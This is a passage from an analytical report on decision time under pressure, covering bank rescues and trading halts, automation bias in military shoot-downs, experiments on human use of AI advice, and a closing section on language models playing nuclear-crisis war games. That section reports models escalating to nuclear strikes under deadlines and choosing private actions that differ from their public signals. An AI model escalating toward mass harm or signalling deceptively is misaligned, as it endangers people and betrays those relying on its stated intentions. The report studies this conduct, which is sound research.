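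These figures cover only the banks and the taxpayers who paid for the plan. They leave out jobs and businesses that the rescue may have saved, and any harm from bankers later taking more risks because they expected another rescue. They also compare the October plan with having no such plan, so they don't show whether the two weeks in Congress were worth it. The 2008 draft gives some evidence on that question, because it ranked Paulson's original plan as even more expensive for taxpayers than the revised one. This suggests the change of plan was an improvement, though the ranking may be unreliable because the draft's other figures shifted so much.

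### The credit test

| Decision | Early option | Final choice | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | Bankruptcy on Friday | Sale on Sunday | A Fed loan, then an offer from JPMorgan |
| Lehman | Bankruptcy unless a bank bought it | Bankruptcy | Nothing |
| AIG | No public money | $85 billion loan | Lehman's failure and the lack of private lenders |
| Bailout | Buying bad assets | Buying bank shares | A broader law and a worsening panic |

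Bear Stearns comes closest to meeting the conditions. Its managers and the SEC expected it to go bankrupt on Friday, and the weekend gave them time to find a buyer. The Fed's loan, which was fully secured and repaid on Monday, kept the danger of waiting low. Whether the case meets the fourth condition is uncertain, because nobody knows how markets would have reacted to a bankruptcy in March. Geithner's fears are plausible given what happened after Lehman's bankruptcy. Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that in September and October all but one of the most important American financial firms were at serious risk of failing.

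Lehman does not meet the third condition, because neither the six months nor the weekend changed what officials would do without a buyer. They changed their minds about AIG largely because of what they learned from Lehman's bankruptcy, which was very costly. If they had lent to Lehman, they might have kept refusing to lend to AIG for longer.

The bailout meets the first condition and probably the third, because Congress broadened the Treasury's powers before Paulson needed them. The second is doubtful, since buying bad assets was more likely to be slow and expensive than dangerous. The fourth is also doubtful, because if that plan had failed, Paulson could have gone back to Congress for the power to buy shares. On the fifth, the delay improved the law but also gave lenders two more weeks to withdraw their money. Most of the improvement didn't require the delay, because the Treasury could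 have written a broader proposal during the summer, when an extra week of thinking would have done little harm.

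## Do imposed pauses stop financial panics?

Authorities can sometimes create decision time by stopping withdrawals or trading. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for a week, and many stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading after a large price move. These pauses are the closest thing finance has to experiments on decision time, because they start and stop at recorded times. They are still poor experiments, because they happen when markets are already in trouble and nobody can see what would have happened without them.

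### How a pause could help or backfire

During a pause, regulators can examine a bank's books, officials can look for a buyer (as they did over weekends in 2008), and investors can check whether a rumour is true. A government can also announce a guarantee, a promise to cover depositors' losses.

A pause by itself gives people little reason to stop pulling their money out. If officials close a shaky bank for a week and reopen it with nothing changed, an overnight lender that keeps lending to it still risks a large loss for little gain. A guarantee protects the lender from that loss, so it can keep lending without knowing whether the bank is sound.

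People may also rush to sell before a pause begins, which can make the pause more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an investor needs cash by the afternoon. Selling now would cost her 1% more than waiting for a calmer market, but if she waits and a halt traps her, she will lose 4%. She should sell now if she thinks the chance of a halt is above one in four. Her sale pushes the price down and makes a halt more likely, so investors who would sell only if the chance were above one in three start selling too.

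### The bank holidays of 1933

On 14 February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks to save one of them, the Union Guardian Trust Company of Detroit. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, argues that this set off the panic he wanted to prevent, because it confirmed people's fear that banks were unsafe. Depositors in other states hurried to withdraw cash while they could. The governor of Ohio publicly denied that he needed a holiday, and Indiana's governor promised there would be none. Maryland's governor declared one on 24 February. By the evening of 4 March, banks in 28 states had closed, and those in the other states had closed in part or were limiting withdrawals.

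Roosevelt, who had just taken office, announced a four-day national bank holiday on Sunday 5 March and extended it on Thursday. On Sunday 12 March he explained on the radio that only sound banks would reopen, and the first ones opened the next morning. Silber's figures for currency in circulation show what people did with their cash.

| Week ending, 1933 | Currency in circulation |
|---|---|
| 8 February | $5.47 billion |
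| 1 March | $6.43 billion |
| 8 March | $7.25 billion |
| 15 March | $6.98 billion |
| 22 March | $6.32 billion |
| 29 March | $6.07 billion |

The public had taken out $1.78 billion in four weeks and put back $1.18 billion, about two-thirds of it, in the next three. Share prices also jumped. The Dow Jones index rose 15.34% on 15 March, its first day of trading since the 3rd. Silber checked whether that was unusual for a gap of eight trading days. The standard deviation of daily returns was 2.48%, so over eight days it would be about

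2.48% × √8 ≈ 7.0%.

The rise was about twice that.

Congress changed the law that week. The Emergency Banking Act, passed on 9 March, let the Federal Reserve issue emergency currency against banks' assets, so a reopened bank could pay everyone who wanted to withdraw. The government can't also have worked out which banks were sound in that time. The historian Frederick Lewis Allen thought this was impossible in a few days, and the economist Barrie Wigmore found that officials had no standards for deciding.

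The regional Reserve Banks could still have refused to lend against risky assets. On 11 March the Treasury secretary sent the New York Fed a telegram in which Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses. The New York Fed's minutes described the Reserve Banks as "in effect guarantors" of deposits in the reopened banks. The public didn't know about the telegram, but the New York Times reported that some bankers saw the new law as a moral guarantee. Silber concludes that deposits in the reopened banks were effectively 100% insured.

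The contrast with Michigan suggests that the guarantee mattered more than the closure. Michigan closed its banks without a guarantee, and the panic spread. But the national holiday also left no open banks for frightened depositors to run on, and it came with a new president. The economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore think the holiday did little for share prices, which they say rose because Roosevelt let the dollar fall and committed himself to inflation. That could explain why shares kept rising until July, but it doesn't explain as well why people took cash back to their banks in the first two weeks.

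The closure was still useful because it gave Congress four days to pass the law and the government time to start printing the money. It also let the government leave out the banks it didn't want to back. On 12 April, 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed, so the rescue didn't immediately help their customers.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, traced the worst of the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index.

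| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed traders sell contracts they have just bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed traders buy and sell more than 27,000 contracts, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses E-mini trading |
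| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund set its program to sell at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed firms raised that volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had appeared.

In Senate testimony, Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that owns the futures exchange, described the last moments before the pause. The price dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was usually a quarter of a point, but for less than a thousandth of a second it widened to 6.5 points. This set off a rule that stops trading for five seconds so that more orders can arrive.

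Five seconds is too short for people to deliberate about anything difficult. But the E-mini's immediate problem was a shortage of buy orders, and computers and traders could send those quickly. Individual shares had no such pause that day. The regulators counted more than 20,000 share trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, including some at a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

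The timing makes it plausible that the pause stopped the fall in the E-mini, though the selling might have run out around then anyway. An advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, warned that five seconds could be too short if important news were moving the market.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of American share trading, had no automatic pause for the system that failed on 1 August 2012. In the days before, Knight had installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. A change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that stopped this function once an order was filled. So when customers'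 orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending more orders to the market.

Knight Capital's trading program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the faulty orders. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, the firm's system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error. Nobody acted on these because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but going over the limit didn't stop the orders.

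Engineers then looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old function there too. If Knight had disconnected the system first, the same 45 minutes of deliberation would have cost far less. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance for its engineers on when to disconnect a system.

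### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall stopped it for the rest of the day, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

The index fell that far on the first trading day, Monday 4 January, after weak manufacturing figures. Investors kept selling after the 15-minute pause, and the market shut about 90 minutes early, as DW's *China share trade halted* (2016) reported. On Thursday the market closed after 13 minutes of trading. The authorities suspended the rule that night, and Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) called it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets. By then share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since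 the end of December, according to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016).

Once trading resumed after a 5% fall, a further drop of only about two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who needed to sell had a good reason to do it immediately. Deng Ge, a spokesman for the Chinese regulator, said that the breaker wasn't the main reason for the slump but that its harm outweighed its benefit. That seems fair, because the bad economic news was real and a 15-minute halt did nothing to change it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two days, similarly found that the halts delayed the market in settling on a price and contributed to higher volatility.

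### Do people really rush to sell before a halt?

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, investors who might get stuck with their shares during a halt are less willing to hold them, so the price must fall further to attract buyers. The breaker therefore lowers prices even on days when it never halts trading.

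They then looked for the same pattern in E-mini trades between 2013 and 2020, measuring how far the market was from the next halt. As the market got closer, prices swung more, further sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. The swings also grew faster near the trigger, as the model predicted. These results fit the magnet effect, but they don't prove that the breaker caused the pattern. A market that has just fallen 6% is likely to be volatile anyway, because whatever caused the fall is still frightening people.

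*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that hit their individual daily price ceilings during a market collapse. The pull towards the ceiling became six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. This suggests that buyers as well as sellers may hurry to trade when a halt is near, although the sample is too small to show how common this is.

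### The American halts of March 2020

The American market-wide breaker stopped trading only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. It then stopped trading four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread. Each time, the S&P 500 had fallen 7% from the previous day's close, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The table uses times and prices from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021).

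| Date, March 2020 | Halt began | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index ended lower than the level that had stopped trading. So the halts didn't stop prices from falling, but they could still have made trading more orderly. During each halt, exchanges collected orders for an auction to set new opening prices. The working group found that prices fluctuated less after these auctions, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

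The group consisted of representatives of the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, advised by large trading and investment firms, so they were partly judging their own system. Extreme volatility also tends to fade even without a trading halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* had a more mixed result, finding more volatility and a wider gap between buying and selling prices just after reopening, but also more buying of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model of the magnet effect, told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the trigger. He thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

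Researchers at WFE, the stock exchanges' global trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before these halts, which counts against the magnet effect. This may not contradict Chen and colleagues, who studied seven years of trading. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, including one after a single second on 16 March, so traders had hardly any time to rush. There are also very few halts to study. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers six countries but includes only nine halts from that month.

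On 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 closed about 6% down without reaching the 7% trigger. This is weak evidence against a very strong magnet effect, which would have made a halt likely. It is only one day, and the rule doesn't allow a 15-minute halt from 3:25 p.m. onwards, so late sellers had no halt to fear unless the fall reached 20%.

### Silicon Valley Bank

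Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent mainly to technology companies and held their deposits, mostly in accounts above the federal insurance limit. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 its parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities, was taking a $1.8 billion loss and wanted to raise new capital. The run started the next day. The Federal Reserve compared the run with two bank failures from 2008.

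| Bank | Withdrawals | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachovia, 2008 | About $10 billion | 8 days | About $1.3 billion |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | $19 billion | 16 days | About $1.2 billion |
| SVB, 9 March 2023 | Over $40 billion | 1 day | Over $40 billion |
| SVB, 10 March 2023 (expected) | Over $100 billion | 1 day | Over $100 billion |

Thursday's withdrawals and those the managers expected on Friday came to about 85% of SVB's deposits. Many customers had the same investors and followed the same news on social media, so they decided to leave at about the same time. California's bank regulator closed the bank on Friday.

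Supervisors had known about serious weaknesses for much longer. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Officials spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix some of its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it. The Federal Reserve later called its own supervision "too deliberative" because staff kept collecting evidence and looking for consensus while the bank got worse.

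The bank hadn't prepared for a run either. In 2022 it never tested whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency, and it didn't have the right collateral arrangements. The Federal Reserve thinks better arrangements probably wouldn't have saved SVB but might have made its failure more orderly.

Closing SVB on a Friday gave officials a weekend to act. On Sunday 12 March 2023, the government announced that all SVB depositors would have access to all their money on Monday. As in 1933, officials used the pause to remove depositors' reason to run.

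### Markets that rarely close

Nights and weekends give most markets a pause that nobody has to impose, but some markets don't close for them. Cryptocurrency exchanges never close. In March 2025 Nasdaq announced plans to trade shares 24 hours a day, five days a week. That would keep the weekend pause but remove most of the overnight one, which officials used to work on the first loan to Bear Stearns.

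Longer trading hours would also leave a gap in the safeguards. Under the rules that the MWCB Working Group reviewed, the market-wide breaker starts monitoring the S&P 500 only at 9:30 a.m. Share index futures already trade overnight, but they have their own price limits, which the exchange widened from 5% to 7% in October 2020 to match the first trigger for shares. If many more people start trading shares at night, regulators will need either a similar limit or a breaker that works overnight, when there may be few buyers.

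### What made some pauses work?

| Pause | What changed during it | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan banks, February 1933 | No guarantee for depositors | Panic spread to other states |
| All US banks, March 1933 | The government in effect guaranteed the banks it reopened | Two-thirds of the withdrawn cash came back within three weeks |
| E-mini futures, May 2010 | New buy orders could arrive | Prices recovered |
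| Chinese shares, January 2016 | The bad economic news remained | Selling resumed, and the market closed for the day |
| US shares, March 2020 | Exchanges collected orders for an auction | Calmer trading, but further falls on three of the four days |

The pauses that worked best dealt with the reason people were selling or withdrawing. A shortage of orders can end in seconds, but depositors who fear losing their savings need a believable promise that their money is safe. A short halt or an auction can do little about a pandemic or a weak economy, and falling prices may be a reasonable response to either. Chen would prefer regulators to halt a market when there are direct signs that it has stopped working, rather than whenever prices fall by a set amount. That would avoid some unnecessary halts, but somebody would have to make the judgement quickly, and traders might find halts harder to predict.

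The length of a useful pause also depends on how much officials have prepared. Roosevelt's advisers modelled their emergency currency on a 1908 law that the Treasury had used to stop a panic in 1914. If they had needed to invent the scheme, the banks might have had to stay closed much longer than a week.

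## How do people use automated warnings and advice when they have little time?

Under time pressure, people accept more of a machine's wrong advice, but in experiments they have often still done better with the machine's advice than without it. In the nuclear false alarms, officers doubted their computers' warnings in time. Military crews in 1988, 2003 and 2020 had minutes or seconds to identify an aircraft, misidentified it and killed people.

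### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the most advanced radar and anti-aircraft missile system of its day. It was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history for the US Navy.

| Local time | Event |
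|---|---|
| 9:43 a.m. | Vincennes opens fire on the gunboats |
| 9:47 | Flight 655 takes off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that fighters also use |
| Soon afterwards | An operator identifies it as an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 9:53:45 | The aircraft is about 15 nautical miles away |
| 9:54:05 | Captain William Rogers gives the order to fire |

The times for the last two events come from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It opens with a review by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who put Rogers's decision time at less than five minutes. During those minutes, one of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other sent loose objects flying around the control room.

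| | What the crew believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Military | Civilian |
| Height | Descending | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet |
| Speed | 450 knots | About 360 knots |
| Timetable | No airliner due | A regular flight, running late |

The military signal probably came from an F-14 on the ground. The operator had pointed the ship's identification equipment at the airport and had to move its search window by hand to follow the airliner. If he left the window where it was, he would have kept picking up signals from the runway.

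The mistake about altitude is stranger, because the reports to Rogers were correct until the last 20 to 30 seconds before his decision. Crowe called it the most puzzling error, and the investigators never fully explained it. Cox thinks a reused track number caused it. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received a correct report about the jet instead of the airliner.

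The displays made this harder to notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported that the large screens Rogers was probably watching didn't show speed or altitude. Crowe recommended looking into a label that would say "ascending" or "descending". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

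Crowe argued that none of the errors was decisive. He said the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label, and that it was closing at five or six miles a minute and didn't answer warnings. But Crowe had a reason to defend the crew. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists mistakes in his first public account, where he said the airliner was diving outside its air corridor.

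Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, had about as much time and correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He had pointed his missile radar at it, expecting a fighter pilot to react, and got no reaction. His radar also showed that it was climbing steadily. He didn't pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes better information than he had.

The comparison is partly unfair to Rogers, because Carlson wasn't in a gun battle. But Rogers had created some of the pressure by chasing the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders. More minutes might have saved the airliner, but a few seconds spent checking whether it was climbing might also have been enough, if the right number had been easy to see.

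### The Patriot errors and Flight 752

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and identification and to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

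Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the loss of the Tornado and reported in 2004 that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, trained to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The ministry thought that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Crews learned not to wait because waiting is dangerous when the missile is real.

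On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators said that the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from a different direction. The operator couldn't reach his command centre and fired without permission. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. These explanations come from the government whose forces fired, and Canada, which lost many citizens, complained that they left too much unexplained. The same government had left the airport open that night although it expected an American attack, and closing it would have protected the airliner whatever the crew did.

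| Case | The machine | How people read it | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Accurate sensor data, poorly displayed | Crew attached other planes' data to the airliner | Under five minutes |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Wrong classification | Crew trusted it | About a minute |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Wrong alignment, which the crew hadn't corrected | Operator mistook an airliner for an attack | Ten seconds, by Iran's account |

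In all three cases, the lack of time mainly stopped people from catching the original mistake, which had another cause.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead someone to follow a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crew did, or to miss a danger because no alarm went off. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Doubting a machine isn't a bias when there are good reasons to, as Petrov had in 1983.

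It can be hard to tell which bias caused an accident. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) treat Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion because, they say, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. Crowe, however, wrote that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. It had picked up a civilian signal and accurate altitudes, but people had to work out what these meant. The crew's error therefore looks more like misreading data than refusing advice. Carlson is a clearer example of misplaced trust that day, because he kept a correct judgement to himself in deference to a better machine.

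### When should the advice arrive?

Making people think before they see the machine's answer can reduce automation bias. Recent experiments suggest this works better when they have plenty of time.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 Americans to play city councillors. In the scenario, a company had polluted the town's water and was offering to deal with the pollution if the council dropped its lawsuits. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and write an essay defending a decision. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, throughout the task, and others only for the first third, only for the last third, or not at all. The score counted valid arguments, references and comments on sources, minus errors.

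| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did best, and those who got it late did worst. Many in the late group said they had too little time left to use the chatbot well. With 30 minutes the order reversed, although the differences between individual groups were too small to be statistically reliable. The extra 20 minutes added about three or four points for people who began on their own, but only about one for those who began with the chatbot. Early help may therefore reduce the value of more time.

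Late advice also led people with 30 minutes to give a less one-sided case than people who had no chatbot, though both groups made about as many arguments. Some had written only objections to the company's offer, then added points in its favour after consulting the chatbot.

This experiment can't show how people handle a false warning, because Zhi and colleagues found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented the documents. More arguments also raise the score, but they don't necessarily mean the decision was right.

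*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested how AI assistance affected people's accuracy on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. The AI had answered only 46 of them correctly. Seeing its answers made people much more accurate on those 46 but brought no meaningful gain on the other 76, where they adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not. Giving people smaller parts of a question to work on, without showing them the AI's answer, didn't produce the same imbalance between the two groups of questions. Dividing the work this way may be useful when there is enough time to do it.

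### What a timer does to trust

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people 20 minutes to solve logic puzzles about which medicines to prescribe to imaginary aliens. To add time pressure, they showed half the participants a countdown for the whole session and another that recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each puzzle.

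The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw its advice immediately, while others had to give their own answer first and could then change it. A second-best answer earned half a point.

| | No advice | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad or second-best advice accepted, no timer | – | 41% | 36% |
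| Bad or second-best advice accepted, timer | – | 59% | 44% |
| Average score, no timer | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Average score, timer | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle, timer | 44 | 41 | 55 |

Time pressure made people much more likely to follow bad AI advice when they saw it before answering. Answering before seeing the advice limited this effect but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. People under time pressure still scored far higher with advice than without it, whether they saw it before or after answering, because the AI was right more often than they were on their own. Ignoring the AI to avoid automation bias would have led to more mistakes.

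The best arrangement depends on how many decisions someone has to make. People who saw the advice first earned about

0.74 × 60/41 ≈ 1.08 points a minute,

compared with

0.76 × 60/55 ≈ 0.83

for those who answered first. A doctor with a long queue of patients might reasonably prefer the faster method. Someone deciding whether to fire at one aircraft gets nothing from a higher rate of decisions, and should spend the extra 14 seconds if they are available.

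People who relied heavily on the AI early in the session usually did so later too. On hard puzzles with the timer running, making these people answer first raised their score from 55% to 70%. Everyone else scored about the same either way. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off and found that it didn't reliably make people accept more bad advice. Once people had worked under the timer, they kept working quickly after it was gone. Crews who train in a hurry might also keep hurrying when they don't need to.

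### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to the one on Vincennes. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants learned to tell friendly planes from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden planes. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The survey described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

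People changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. This fits the idea that knowing a little about AI makes people overconfident in it, but these rates count all switches, including correct ones. Participants averaged only 2.65 right out of 5 in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source.

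In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice on the easier planes 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was.

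Military training may explain this, but the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. They got 77% right during practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, and they took the test three years later, when people were more used to AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably misleading. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect

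702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

trials with AI advice, close to the 1,592 in their count. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with someone's first answer, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that some people may have kept their answer out of confidence rather than distrust.

Neither study isolates the effect of time, because the rounds with less of it could also have better-hidden planes.

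### Time to check the machine

Commanders want automated help most when events move too fast for people to work through the data themselves, which is also when they have the least time to find out whether the machine is wrong. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) applies this to nuclear warning. Supporters hope that AI would detect launches faster and leave leaders more time. The paper argues that even a very accurate system could make a rare, catastrophic mistake, so officers would have to check it, which could use up the time saved.

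Suppose officers need *h* minutes to judge a warning without AI and *m* minutes to get an answer with it. If checking that answer takes *v* minutes, AI gives them more time only if

*v* < *h* − *m*.

For example, if AI cuts a six-minute task to one minute, checking its output must take less than five minutes to save any time. In 1979 and 1980, officers needed about one to three minutes to see that their sensors showed no missiles, so a similar check could still leave some time saved. Working out why an opaque AI system reached its conclusion could take much longer. The worst arrangement would be for the AI to combine data from every sensor and leave officers with nothing separate to compare it with.

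Making the system more accurate doesn't fully solve the problem, because officers who rarely see a false warning get little practice at recognising one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Sometimes an organisation creates the time shortage itself. Amoroso and colleagues discuss reports by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on how Israel's military used AI to suggest bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources said superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced, and one said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. If the sources were right, however, commanders could have given reviewers more time, which nobody can do for a crew facing an incoming missile.

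### Captains and presidents

The people in these experiments risked a small bonus or a little course credit. Higher stakes might make a commander check more carefully, or panic and accept the first answer offered. The experiments can't show which is more likely. The West Point cadets were the subjects most like real commanders, but they were about 22 years old and sitting at a computer. The tasks also had correct answers that the researchers knew, whereas a leader may have to guess what an opponent intends.

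Participants also worked alone and saw the machine's advice themselves. Rogers relied on what his crew told him about the aircraft's height, and at least four of them believed it was descending. The investigators couldn't establish whether they had reached that view independently. A president would be even further removed from the sensors, because several officers would have judged a warning before it reached the White House. A general might pass on a machine's mistake as their own opinion, and a president trained to be sceptical of AI might not realise that there was any AI output to question.

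## What do AI models do when a simulated nuclear crisis has a deadline?

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly held back and lost in simulated nuclear crises without a deadline, but it became much more aggressive and usually won when there was one. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports this result from games in which three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The games are useful evidence about how a deadline can change a model's choices, but much weaker evidence about whether more time to think would improve those choices.

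### How the game worked

Payne tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for 21 games in all. The two imaginary states, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more nuclear weapons, and Beta has a much larger army. Nine games were open-ended, though the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns.

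On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides acted at the same time. The models picked their actions from 30 written descriptions. Payne arranged these as a ladder and gave each one a number that the models couldn't see.

| Number | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession, from surrender to a symbolic gesture |
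| 0 | Return all forces to where they started |
| 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, a test explosion and threats |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Wider nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of an all-out nuclear attack |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities |

The side that chose the higher-numbered action gained territory, and a bigger gap between the two actions brought a bigger gain. A lead of 5 points won the game immediately. If neither side had led by that much by the deadline, the one with more territory won. Threats at 850 and 950 counted as only 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon. These rules reward escalation, so a model could win by handling the crisis very dangerously.

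### What changed with a deadline

| Games won, leaving out self-play | Open-ended | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

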